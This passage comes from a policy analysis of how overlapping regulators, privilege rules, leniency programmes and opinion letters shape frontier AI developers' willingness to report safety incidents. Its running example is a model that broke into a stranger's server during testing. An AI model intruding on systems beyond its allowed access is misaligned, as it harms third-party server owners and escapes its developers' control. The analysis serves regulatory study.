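Other appeals courts disagreed. In Permian v. United States (1981), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a company should not be able to choose which opponents see its secrets. The Third Circuit agreed in Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines (1991), even though Westinghouse said the Justice Department had promised confidentiality. It reasoned that the privilege exists so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers, not to encourage companies to cooperate with the government.

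The Second Circuit ruled against the company in In re Steinhardt Partners in 1993, but left open the possibility of protection in other cases, such as when an agency had agreed to keep the material confidential. In 2002, the Sixth Circuit rejected every form of selective waiver in In re Columbia/HCA, even though the company had a confidentiality agreement with the Justice Department. The Tenth Circuit rejected selective waiver in 2006, and the Ninth did so in 2012. Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008, which limits how far a waiver extends to other documents but does not adopt selective waiver. Congress had already made an exception for banks that give documents to their supervisors.

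These rulings affect explanations of test results more than the results themselves. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer can tell an agency when the break-in happened and hand over the logs without disclosing its lawyers' analysis. But that analysis may contain what the agency most wants to know, such as why the safeguards failed and whether managers ignored a warning.

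A private lawsuit can change the decision to report in the same way as a second agency. Suppose the developer faces a $50 million lawsuit from the server's owner instead of an attorney general. If handing over the lawyers' report would raise its chance of losing from 20% to 40%, that adds $10 million to the expected cost of reporting. This is twice the developer's original margin, so it would be better off reporting only the bare facts, or nothing.

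The rule is also harder on companies that disclose voluntarily than on those that resist. A company that objects to a demand and hands over a document only under a court order will usually keep its privilege against others.

### Several vetoes over one release

An agency that cannot punish a company can still discourage disclosure if it can hold up the release. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) explains what happens in an anticommons, where several parties can each refuse access to the same resource. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people may use a resource such as a pasture and nobody can keep the others out.

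Their example is a parking lot next to a village. One person sells green permits and another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. Each seller sets a price without considering that a higher price also reduces the other seller's sales. Together they charge more than a single owner would, so fewer people park and the sellers earn less in total.

Buchanan and Yoon model a parking lot where each driver must buy a permit from every seller, and the sellers set their prices separately. They show that if drivers' willingness to pay falls in a straight line as more cars use the lot, n sellers will reduce use to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if parking were free. If 100 cars would park for free, 50 would park when there is one seller and about 33 when there are two.

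| Permits required | Total price | Cars parked | Combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
| 2 | $6.67 | 33 | $222 |
| 5 | $8.33 | 17 | $139 |
| 10 | $9.09 | 9 | $83 |

They suggest that the same thing happens with official permits. On a visit to Sardinia, Buchanan heard about an entrepreneur who wanted to build a seaside and hunting resort but needed separate permission from several regional agencies, such as the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency, any of which could stop the project.

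Each agency can ask for more tests, more documents or another month, and may think its own request reasonable without counting the others' requests. These requests raise D, the developer's cost from the delay that follows a report. If a report led to two consecutive reviews, each causing a $15 million delay, the cost of reporting in the original example would rise from $25 million to $40 million, while the cost of silence would still be $30 million. Running the reviews at the same time would remove most of the extra delay.

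The parking lot is an imperfect comparison. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not be trying to maximise revenue and may need a good reason to refuse a permit. They also accept that environmental agencies have stopped some projects that would have done more harm than good, a possibility the parking example leaves out. Since few authorities can block the release of a frontier model, the problem is more likely to arise if Congress gives more agencies that power or a developer wants to launch in many countries at once.

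### What a second authority can catch

The most direct benefit of a second enforcer is that it also makes violations more expensive. With the regulator alone, reporting is the cheaper choice, and a break-in costs the developer $25 million. Adding an attorney general who offers no leniency makes silence the cheaper choice and raises the cost to $36 million. This gives the developer more reason to prevent break-ins, although it also has more reason to hide any that occur.

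Overlap also protects against mistakes. In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau wrote a well-known defence of duplication in government that opens with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they contain so much redundancy. He warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

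If each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both miss only 9%, and three will all miss fewer than 3%. But if each can veto a release, more reviewers also means more safe models are held back. If each wrongly holds back 10% of safe models, three together will hold back about 27%. More reviewers therefore make most sense where missing a danger is much worse than delaying a safe product, as many people believe is true of the most capable models.

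CAISI and the NSA would find it hard to review a model independently if both relied on the developer's account of how its safeguards worked, because the same omission could mislead them both. A second tester adds more if it has different expertise or designs its own tests.

Having multiple authorities may also reduce regulatory capture, in which a company wins over its regulator. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modeled regulators who might make private deals with the company they oversee. They found that dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can limit such deals and leave society better off. Their result applies when the regulators propose the deals and the company accepts them whatever its private characteristics. For example, a frontier developer that had persuaded one tester to overlook a weak safeguard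 would still have to worry about another body that collected its own incident reports.

This protection conflicts with the developer's wish for confidentiality. If only one agency sees a result and cannot share it, the developer has less to fear from reporting, but nobody else can tell whether the agency ignored the result. One compromise would be to let a second authority check how the agency handled a report without letting it punish the developer for what the report contains.

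The case for redundancy also assumes that every authority does its share of the work. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) treated agencies as having their own aims and choosing how much effort to make. He found that several agencies can be less effective than one because of collective action problems, in which each leaves too much to the others. Suppose one agency working alone would catch 70% of dangerous models. If two agencies relied on each other and each caught only 40%, together they would catch 64%, even if their mistakes were independent.

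Ting concludes that redundancy can still help a political leader whose agencies do not share her aims, but that it helps less if even one agency roughly shares them. By this reasoning, a Congress that trusted CAISI to look hard for dangers would gain less from adding another tester than one that did not.

Sharing findings discourages a developer from reporting, and it can also discourage agencies from investigating. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard studied several legislative overseers who must each pay to audit an agency but can all learn from one audit. At some levels of cost, they audit less than would be best for them as a group, because each can benefit from an audit that another pays for.

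Several agencies can share responsibility for labels and still do little checking, as happened with food labels in the United States. Shen and colleagues point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture review labels under different procedures and definitions, while the FTC handles deceptive advertising. The FDA found in random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Shen and colleagues blame scarce resources as well as divided responsibility, so a single agency with the same budget might not have done much better.

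## Evidence from banks, cartels and other regulated firms

Banking offers a better comparison than food labels because federal and state examiners in the United States have taken turns inspecting the same banks under the same rules. The record on food labels is not enough to establish how one agency would have behaved in place of three.

### Two examiners for one bank

A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal regulator, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it does not. The Riegle Act of 1994 led to rules that let the two supervisors take turns examining the bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market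 risk. A bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium or prevent it from getting approval for a merger.

Supervisors are usually hard to compare because banks choose them. If weak banks prefer a lenient supervisor, a rating could reflect either the supervisor or the bank. Rotation largely removes this problem because a fixed schedule decides which of a bank's two supervisors examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares each bank's ratings under its two supervisors, using examination records for 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

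Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, on a five-point scale. Ratings seldom change, so this gap is about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse, where supervisors have real concerns. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

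The gap was widest for management, which depends most on an examiner's judgement. Two testers of an AI model would probably also disagree more about whether its safeguards were adequate than about how many software flaws it exploited.

The ratings alone do not show whether the states were too soft or the federal examiners too harsh. The gap between state and federal ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and a bank was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later where the gap was one standard deviation larger. Both findings suggest that state examiners acted too late, but Agarwal and colleagues accept that they do not prove it, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random. They wrote in their 2013 draft that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but in the published version they wrote only that it "may" do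 so.

The states also had some reason to be wary of the study. Two of its four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, commented on an early draft.

### What banks reported when the examiner changed

Banks reported different figures depending on which supervisor was in charge. Nonperforming loans, which are at least 90 days overdue or no longer accruing interest, averaged 1.16% of a bank's lending. That share was 0.038 percentage points, or about 3%, higher when a federal supervisor was in charge. Banks also reported more capital and lower profits under federal supervisors, though their lending grew at the same rate.

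The FDIC's turn to inspect a bank does not cause its borrowers to fall behind on their payments, so much of the difference probably lies in what banks chose to record, or what examiners made them record. Agarwal and colleagues think federal examiners were forcing banks to correct problems. If they are right, the figures show how much more a firm reveals to a stricter inspector who already has access to its books, but not whether the firm would have invited the inspector in.

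Some banks' costs, profits and reported bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as window-dressing. Such window-dressing may have hidden part of the difference between the two supervisors, so the true gap in strictness could be larger than 0.095. An AI developer that knows which agency will test its next model can prepare for that agency in the same way.

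### Choosing a softer supervisor

A lenient supervisor can attract business. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new state-chartered banks opened or moved in where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. This is only a correlation, but individual banks have been willing to switch to a more lenient supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. One of its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely, and another had criticised a type of mortgage it sold.

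State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap in leniency between state and federal examiners by about half. State examiners were also more lenient with large banks, which employ more people, pay higher fees to the state and can more easily afford to switch supervisors.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of corruption and found none. States where many examiners later moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners, whereas they should have been softer if examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job. There was weaker evidence that states with more experienced examiners, or that spent more of their budget on training, came closer to the federal standard.

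A frontier developer has customers in every state, so it cannot choose its state attorney general in this way, but it can choose which voluntary tester, if any, sees a model first. CAISI depends on developers for access, so it has a reason to avoid becoming the tester they dread. Its small budget also makes it harder to hire and keep experienced staff.

### What happened when supervisors began taking turns

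Before state and federal supervisors began alternating examinations, many state banks faced both in every examination period. The change therefore gives some idea of what is lost when two agencies divide the work.

Agarwal and colleagues followed state banks for two years before and after they began to rotate, comparing them with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision had not changed. After the switch, the state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the comparison group. Their overheads fell, as Congress had hoped. But the share of loans they reported as nonperforming also fell by 0.15 percentage points, about four times the difference in that share between federal and state turns.

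Agarwal and colleagues think weaker supervision is a more likely explanation than better loans, because the stricter supervisor now examined the banks only half as often. They assume that the stricter supervisor's view had prevailed when the two supervisors worked together. They also had to infer from the records when each bank's supervisors began to alternate, since some states had made their own arrangements before the Riegle Act.

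If CAISI and the NSA took turns testing models, developers would save time, but the country would lose some of the benefit of having the stricter agency test every model. A joint review would keep that benefit and still spare developers a second round of questions.

### The cost of answering to many agencies

For firms outside banking, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured how widely federal agencies share responsibility for the same subjects. They collected rules, proposed rules and notices published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, between 1994 and 2019. Software sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. A topic is more fragmented if the text about it comes from many agencies.

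Kalmenovitz and colleagues then measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic. As an invented example, suppose one topic has a fragmentation score of 0.8 and another 0.2. A company that devotes three-quarters of its report to the first topic and a quarter to the second scores 0.65 (0.75 × 0.8 plus 0.25 × 0.2). With the proportions reversed, it would score 0.35. As a check, they confirmed that more agencies mention the high-scoring companies by name.

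Companies with higher scores spent more of their revenue on overheads, had lower productivity and profits, and grew more slowly in both sales and assets. *Regulatory Fragmentation* links high scores to fewer new companies entering an industry, and in the published version Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that small firms become more likely to leave. Some of the overhead seems to be staff. Drexel LeBow's *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, links fragmentation to more hiring, presumably of people to handle the extra requirements.

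Heavily regulated industries may have both more agencies and more rules, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for the amount of text on each topic, as well as for company size and range of business. They compared companies in the same industry and year, and followed each company as its own score changed. These checks make other explanations for the results less likely. But a company writes its own annual report, so its score can change because its managers have started to worry about a subject rather than because more agencies now regulate it.

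The harm was significantly smaller where agencies wrote documents together. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that inconsistent requirements cost companies more than duplicated ones. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic conflicted with British and European testing of the company's models. This conflict was a greater burden than two agencies asking for the same test would have been.

Fragmentation can also hide information that a firm has already disclosed. Some American banks file their public reports with a bank regulator rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fragmented Securities Regulation* presents research suggesting that this makes the filings harder to find and leaves investors less informed. Similarly, a safety report that a developer files with one state would be of little use to a tester who did not know where to look.

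These costs count against overlap, but a full assessment would also include its benefits. Kalmenovitz and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether federal regulation works. Their score leaves out state and foreign authorities, and they did not study whether companies told agencies less. Higher costs could discourage disclosure by raising D, the expense of each report in the condition for reporting, but only if the costs came from reporting itself. If a developer must pay lawyers to keep up with five agencies whether or not it discloses anything, that expense gives it no extra reason to withhold information.

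### Cartels that operate in two countries

Cartel cases are a closer parallel to a developer deciding whether to confess. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Many antitrust authorities run leniency programmes, in which the first member to confess escapes the fine. But amnesty in one country does not bind authorities in another, and it does not normally protect a company from lawsuits by customers who overpaid.

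*Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation* (Choi and Gerlach, 2010) models two companies that fix prices in two countries. Sometimes an authority receives a tip and opens an investigation. The companies can then confess in one country, in both or in neither. The first to confess to an authority pays no fine there, and the second pays the full fine. If both confess at the same time, each has an even chance of being counted as first.

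When the authorities do not cooperate, companies that operate in both countries confess less often than those that operate in only one. A company that colludes in one market may confess because it fears that its partner will, even though both would do better by keeping quiet. Companies that collude in two markets have more future profit to lose if one betrays the other, so each can trust the other more. If both countries open investigations, the companies can give up the cartel in one and protect it in the other.

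Choi and Gerlach find that when antitrust authorities share tips and evidence from investigations but keep confessions confidential, there are more confessions and fewer cartels. Sharing the confessions as well can help or hurt.

An example with invented figures shows why. In each country, a company earns $50 million if the cartel survives the current period, and the full fine is also $50 million. Both authorities have opened investigations and share what they find, so if either proves its case, both can convict. The table gives each company's average result for the period, assuming both companies do the same thing.

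| Chance that each authority proves its case alone | Confess to neither | Confess to one, in confidence | Confess to one, which tells the other | Confess to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$28m | −$15m | −$75m | −$50m |
| 60% | −$68m | −$35m | −$75m | −$50m |

If confessions stay confidential, in both rows the companies do best by confessing to only one authority. If the authorities share confessions, this becomes the worst option, because a company loses its profits in both countries and has a chance of amnesty in only one. The companies must then choose between confessing to both authorities and to neither. At 40% they stay silent, so the authorities lose the one confession they would have had without sharing. At 60% silence is too risky, so the companies confess to both and the authorities gain a second confession.

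Spillover can therefore turn a partial confession into a full one, rather than discourage disclosure, if the authorities are good at finding violations themselves. But violations are hard to find. Choi and Gerlach cite a 1991 estimate by Bryant and Eckard that the American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year.

In September 1995 Canada Pipe pleaded guilty in Canada in exchange for a lower fine. The American authorities were investigating the same industry at the time, but eventually decided they did not have enough evidence to prosecute. In a case about thermal fax paper, by contrast, the Americans won convictions with the help of documents from the Canadian authorities. By 2003 the Justice Department had a policy of not passing a leniency applicant's information to foreign authorities unless the applicant agreed. Its head of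 criminal antitrust enforcement, Scott Hammond, admitted that some people might find this policy problematic but called it a necessary inducement.

Private lawsuits can undo the effect of such a promise. In the first row of the table, the companies are $13 million better off confessing to one authority in confidence than staying silent. If a confession became public and raised the expected cost of customers' claims by $20 million, they would not confess to any authority.

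### Why a fall in confessions is hard to interpret

In *The Death of Antitrust Leniency* (2019), Roberti, Napoleon and colleagues called on enforcers in the United States and abroad to recommit to leniency. The article was advocacy by practising lawyers and an economic consultant, but competition agencies also saw a problem. According to PYMNTS, they published guidance on cross-border leniency in July 2020, partly to reduce companies' disincentives to apply.

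Even a clear drop in leniency applications would have several possible explanations. Companies might fear lawsuits or other authorities. They might also have formed fewer cartels because leniency had worked, learned to hide them better, or seen so few investigations that they no longer saw a need to confess. In Miller's 2009 study of American cartels, which Choi and Gerlach cite, the number of cartels discovered rose around the time the Justice Department introduced its new leniency programme in 1993, then fell sharply. One would expect this pattern if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that remained secret, so the fall alone cannot rule out better concealment.

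Incident reports from AI developers will be just as ambiguous. If reports fall from ten a year to two, developers may have made their models safer, or they may be reporting a smaller share of incidents. A government could tell which only if it had another way of finding incidents, such as reports from the owners of servers that models broke into.

### From thousands of banks to a handful of developers

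Of these sources, the banks' accounts come closest to measuring disclosure directly, because they record what the banks told the authorities under each supervisor. The ratings measure how strict the supervisors were, and the Federal Register study measures what fragmentation cost companies. Miller counted cartel discoveries, including cases that authorities found without a confession.

Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect loans, whereas CAISI sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Banks are also far more numerous than frontier developers, and most are small. In 1996, banks that rotated between FDIC and state examiners had average assets of only $95 million. A difference of a tenth of a point is distinguishable from chance among thousands of banks, but with only five companies under testing agreements, one developer's change of policy could look like an industry-wide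 trend.

The Federal Register study also fits frontier AI imperfectly. It found that regulatory fragmentation keeps out new firms and pushes out small ones, but a leading AI company can afford a large legal department. The greater risk for such a company is that one agency will order something that another forbids. Smaller companies trying to catch up are more likely to struggle with the ordinary costs of compliance, so overlap could leave the market with even fewer developers.

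Cartels look more like frontier AI, because they often involve a few large companies facing authorities in several countries. But leniency programs work partly because every cartel member has partners who could confess first. A developer whose model broke into a server during a test usually has no such partner, so the pressure to disclose has to come from someone else who knows, such as an employee, an outside evaluator or, as with Anthropic's Fable model, another company.

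## Opinion letters: whom they bind and why few firms ask

An employee or a rival who might talk gives a company a reason to disclose. An agency can give it another by offering an opinion letter on a plan the company has not yet carried out. The agency learns about the plan while there is still time to change it, and the company learns whether to expect the agency to object. Few companies ask for a letter, partly because it binds only the agency that issued it, while the information the company submits can reach other agencies.

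The developer whose model broke into a stranger's server can no longer ask for an opinion on the break-in, but it could ask for one on its next steps. Suppose it wants to give rival developers the details of the attack so that they can check their own models. Competitors who exchange information sometimes break antitrust law, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would object.

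### What a company hands over and what it gets back

The Division calls its answers business review letters. To get one, a company must describe its plan and supply "all relevant data", plus anything else the Division asks for, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a guide to the procedure by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Division also asks how important the participants are in their markets. The developer in the example would have to describe the attack, name the rivals it wanted to tell and explain what else they might learn about its unreleased model.

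When the programme was last active, the Division usually took three to six months to reply. The federal review of powerful models takes 30 days, so a developer could finish it and launch its model long before hearing whether it may share a safety finding with a competitor.

Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Division generally answers that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A company that gets the third answer has handed over its documents and waited for months without learning anything more about its legal position.

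Even a favourable letter gives a firm little assurance. In January 2013 the Division told a fuel services company and an aviation company that it had "no present intention" to challenge their proposed joint venture, which would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. One reason was that the plan did not appear to harm competition. Such a letter does not bind even the Division, and Felstead cites a court ruling that a present intention not to act does not give immunity in the future.

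On 5 August 2026, for example, the Division withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. ISS had said at the time that it would advise only on voting and corporate governance and would stay out of companies' operations. The Justice Department said that ISS had since moved into corporate consulting, which the letter never covered. It also said that the letter no longer reflected the Division's view of the firm's practices, and that ISS and one rival control more than 90% of their market.

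The letter had stood for 39 years, so withdrawing it hardly broke a promise, and withdrawing it is not the same as suing. But anyone who wants to sue ISS can now quote the Division's concerns. The timing was also awkward, because the Division had restarted the programme only four weeks earlier, after issuing no letters for five years. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) treats the two events together as an example of the value and limits of such guidance.

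Other letters have not lasted as long. In 2015 the Division approved a change of policy at IEEE, the body that sets technical standards for Wi-Fi. Five years later the Division's new head, Makan Delrahim, called that letter outdated and complained that people had misused it against the owners of essential technology, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Updates 2015 Business Review Letter To IEEE* (2020). An AI developer would have to expect something similar to happen sooner, since the facts in its request might be out of date within months.

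If the answer is unfavourable, the company can drop the plan, change it or go ahead and risk a lawsuit. It can also withdraw its request before the Division replies, but the regulation behind the procedure still lets the Division keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose. The Division has also published companies' requests along with its letters, as the index on the Justice Department's *Business Reviews* page shows. A company can ask the Division to withhold sensitive material, but rivals and plaintiffs may still learn that the plan exists.

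### Four schemes and who can ignore their answers

Other authorities have offered similar letters. In each of these four schemes, someone could still act against a company that had a favourable answer.

| Scheme | Who answers | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| No-action letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC's staff | The SEC's commissioners and private plaintiffs |
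| No-action letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under a policy that it adopted in 2016 and later revised | The bureau | Other federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs |
| Justice Department opinions on foreign bribery | The department's prosecutors | The SEC, which enforces the same law against listed companies |
| European Commission comfort letters, before 2004 | Commission officials | National courts |

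SEC letters are common, probably mainly because the SEC is the enforcer that companies worry about most when they have a question about its rules. Asking has also often required no extra disclosure. For decades, many requests came from companies that wanted to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot at their annual meeting, and those companies had to send the SEC their reasons whether or not they asked for a letter.

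A lender that asks the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about a new product is in a weaker position because state attorneys general also enforce consumer law, and the bureau's letter does not stop them from suing over the product it describes.

To get an opinion on foreign bribery, a company has to tell prosecutors about a payment or deal it suspects might be a crime. A favourable opinion can give it firmer protection than a business review letter, because it creates a presumption in any later Justice Department case that the conduct was lawful. It does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

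The European scheme shows how a letter can lose much of its value even when the authority that wrote it never changes its mind. Companies used to notify the Commission of agreements that might restrict competition, and officials closed many of these files with a comfort letter instead of a formal decision. A national court could still find the agreement void, and a business partner that wanted to escape the contract might ask it to. The notification system ended in 2004, and companies have since had to judge most agreements for themselves.

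### Why taxpayers seldom ask

If doubts about other enforcers were the only problem, companies would eagerly use a scheme in which a single agency gave a binding answer. American tax law has such a scheme. Taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how it would tax a planned transaction, and can rely on the ruling as long as they carry out the transaction substantially as described.

Yet Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that few taxpayers ask for these rulings. The IRS issued 5,782 in 1981 and only 1,436 in 2007. Disputes were common, with taxpayers filing 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 internal appeals in 2007.

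Cost does not seem to explain the low numbers. The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987, and demand was modest even then. The fee rose steeply from 1990 and reached $10,000 by 2007, but the number of rulings hardly changed between 1993 and 2006. The wait is a nuisance, because few rulings arrive in less than 90 days and complex ones can take a year. But an IRS official meets the taxpayer within 21 days of the request and, where possible, says what the ruling is likely to be.

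Givati argues that few taxpayers ask because asking puts them in a worse bargaining position. The IRS audited only about 1% of individual tax returns in 2007, but it examines every transaction that comes with a request. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doubtful reading of the law would save a taxpayer $1 million, and that the IRS rejects that reading half the time it looks. A taxpayer who goes ahead without asking would lose an average of $5,000 of that saving (1% × 50% × $1 million), compared with $500,000 for one who asks first.

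Large companies face audits far more often, but they too can lose by requesting a ruling. An auditor will miss some of the doubtful points in a big company's return, and a request for a ruling alerts the IRS to one of them.

The request also goes to better-informed officials. The IRS's national office writes the rulings, while local offices carry out audits and make more mistakes. Givati argues that taxpayers benefit from those mistakes, because they can appeal the ones that hurt them and say nothing about the rest.

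Publication also makes the national office more cautious. Other taxpayers can read a favourable ruling and expect the same treatment, so the IRS has to consider the revenue it might lose from all of them. A concession during an audit stays private and reduces the revenue from only one taxpayer.

A taxpayer can also gain by acting first. Once it has carried out the transaction, it cannot avoid the tax by changing its plans, so it will fight an adverse decision. The IRS may then have to give way if it does not want to go to court. A taxpayer that asks beforehand can still abandon the transaction, which makes it easier for the IRS to refuse.

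Givati found two advantages to requesting a ruling. The first is protection from penalties, but taxpayers who reasonably interpret an ambiguous law seldom face much risk of them. The second is that the IRS may approve a transaction if it expects the taxpayer would otherwise choose one that brings in less tax, which helps only taxpayers who have such an alternative.

Withdrawn requests suggest that taxpayers think this way. Between 2002 and 2006 the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year, and taxpayers withdrew about 320 of them, or nearly one in five. Givati says taxpayers commonly withdraw when they learn an adverse ruling is coming. The national office then tells the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns how it was likely to rule, so the taxpayer would have been better off not asking.

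Givati did not test these motives separately, and the number of rulings could have other explanations. For example, a taxpayer may not need its own ruling if an earlier one already answers its question. Still, the argument shows that overlap is not the only obstacle, because asking can leave a firm worse off even when only one agency matters and its answer is binding, if that agency would probably not have looked into the issue otherwise.

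### What a letter is worth when several agencies can punish

An invented example shows how much the number of agencies matters. A developer has a plan for which each of four agencies has a 20% chance of imposing a $25 million penalty, so its expected penalties are $5 million per agency and $20 million in total. A request for a letter has an 80% chance of a favourable answer and causes a delay that costs $6 million.

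A letter that binds only the agency that wrote it is worth $4 million to the developer (80% of $5 million). That is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer does not ask for one. If the letter bound all four agencies, it would be worth $16 million (80% of $20 million), and the developer would ask.

This calculation ignores the cost of an unfavourable answer. If the developer goes ahead with the plan anyway, all four agencies hear about the answer, and each becomes twice as likely to impose its penalty, expected penalties rise by $20 million. This happens in one case out of five, so it reduces the value of asking by $4 million.

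| Agencies that the letter binds | Average penalties avoided | Gain from asking after the $6m delay | Gain if an unfavourable answer also doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4m | −$2m | −$6m |
| 2 | $8m | $2m | −$2m |
| 3 | $12m | $6m | $2m |
| 4 | $16m | $10m | $6m |

In the simple version, it is enough for the developer if two agencies honour the letter. Three are enough when an unfavourable answer does damage. Proposals to make one answer bind several agencies could therefore help even if some agencies refused to join.

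The example also overstates the value of letters by assuming that an agency's answer is unrelated to whether it would have penalised the plan. An agency is likely to refuse the same plans it would have punished. If it refused exactly those plans, a favourable letter would save the developer nothing, because no penalty was coming. Only a refusal would be useful, because it would let the developer drop the plan and avoid a $25 million penalty one time in five. That is worth at most $5 million per agency, and less if the plan was valuable. A cautious company might still pay for the certainty, especially if its investors or partners insisted on it.

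### Business review letters for AI safety work

The main proposal to use such letters in frontier AI concerns cooperation between developers, not the release of a model. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that developers ask the Justice Department about plans to work together on safety. These plans might include testing each other's models, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, pooling computing power or agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

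OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. If so, antitrust law is discouraging disclosure between companies before release, when a warning would be most useful.

The legal risk depends heavily on the plan. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive. A joint pause is much harder to defend, because a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to limit output.

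That became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his idea, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

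Not all the companies thought they needed a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that these did not require one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a slowdown.

Federal officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption but willing to talk. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the combination could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, then running the Antitrust Division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes business review letters as one option for companies that want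 more certainty about a particular project.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected antitrust specialists' views on whether developers that coordinate for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and several favoured guidance or a business review letter. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

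### What a favourable letter would leave open

Suppose the Antitrust Division wrote to the developer in the example that it had no present intention to sue over the plan to share details of the attack. The letter would state only the Division's intentions, and the FTC also enforces antitrust law. Ferguson might take the same view of incident sharing, but the developer would have to ask the FTC separately for an advisory opinion.

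State attorneys general can also enforce antitrust law independently. They have recently disagreed publicly with federal enforcers over several large mergers, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a new California ban on unlawful monopolization takes effect in 2027, which will give them more to enforce. That law may matter less to a project shared by several rivals than to a single dominant company, but a developer's lawyers would have to check.

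Private plaintiffs are the most immediate threat. Nine days after Amodei published his proposal, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A business review letter would not have prevented the suit. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can usually collect three times their actual losses, so damages could be far larger than in the invented example. A letter might still help in court, because judges can treat agency guidance as persuasive, according to Mondaq.

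The Justice Department, the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs correspond roughly to the four agencies in the invented example. The letter binds none of them fully. It gives some reassurance about the Justice Department but influences the others less, and foreign competition authorities could ignore it.

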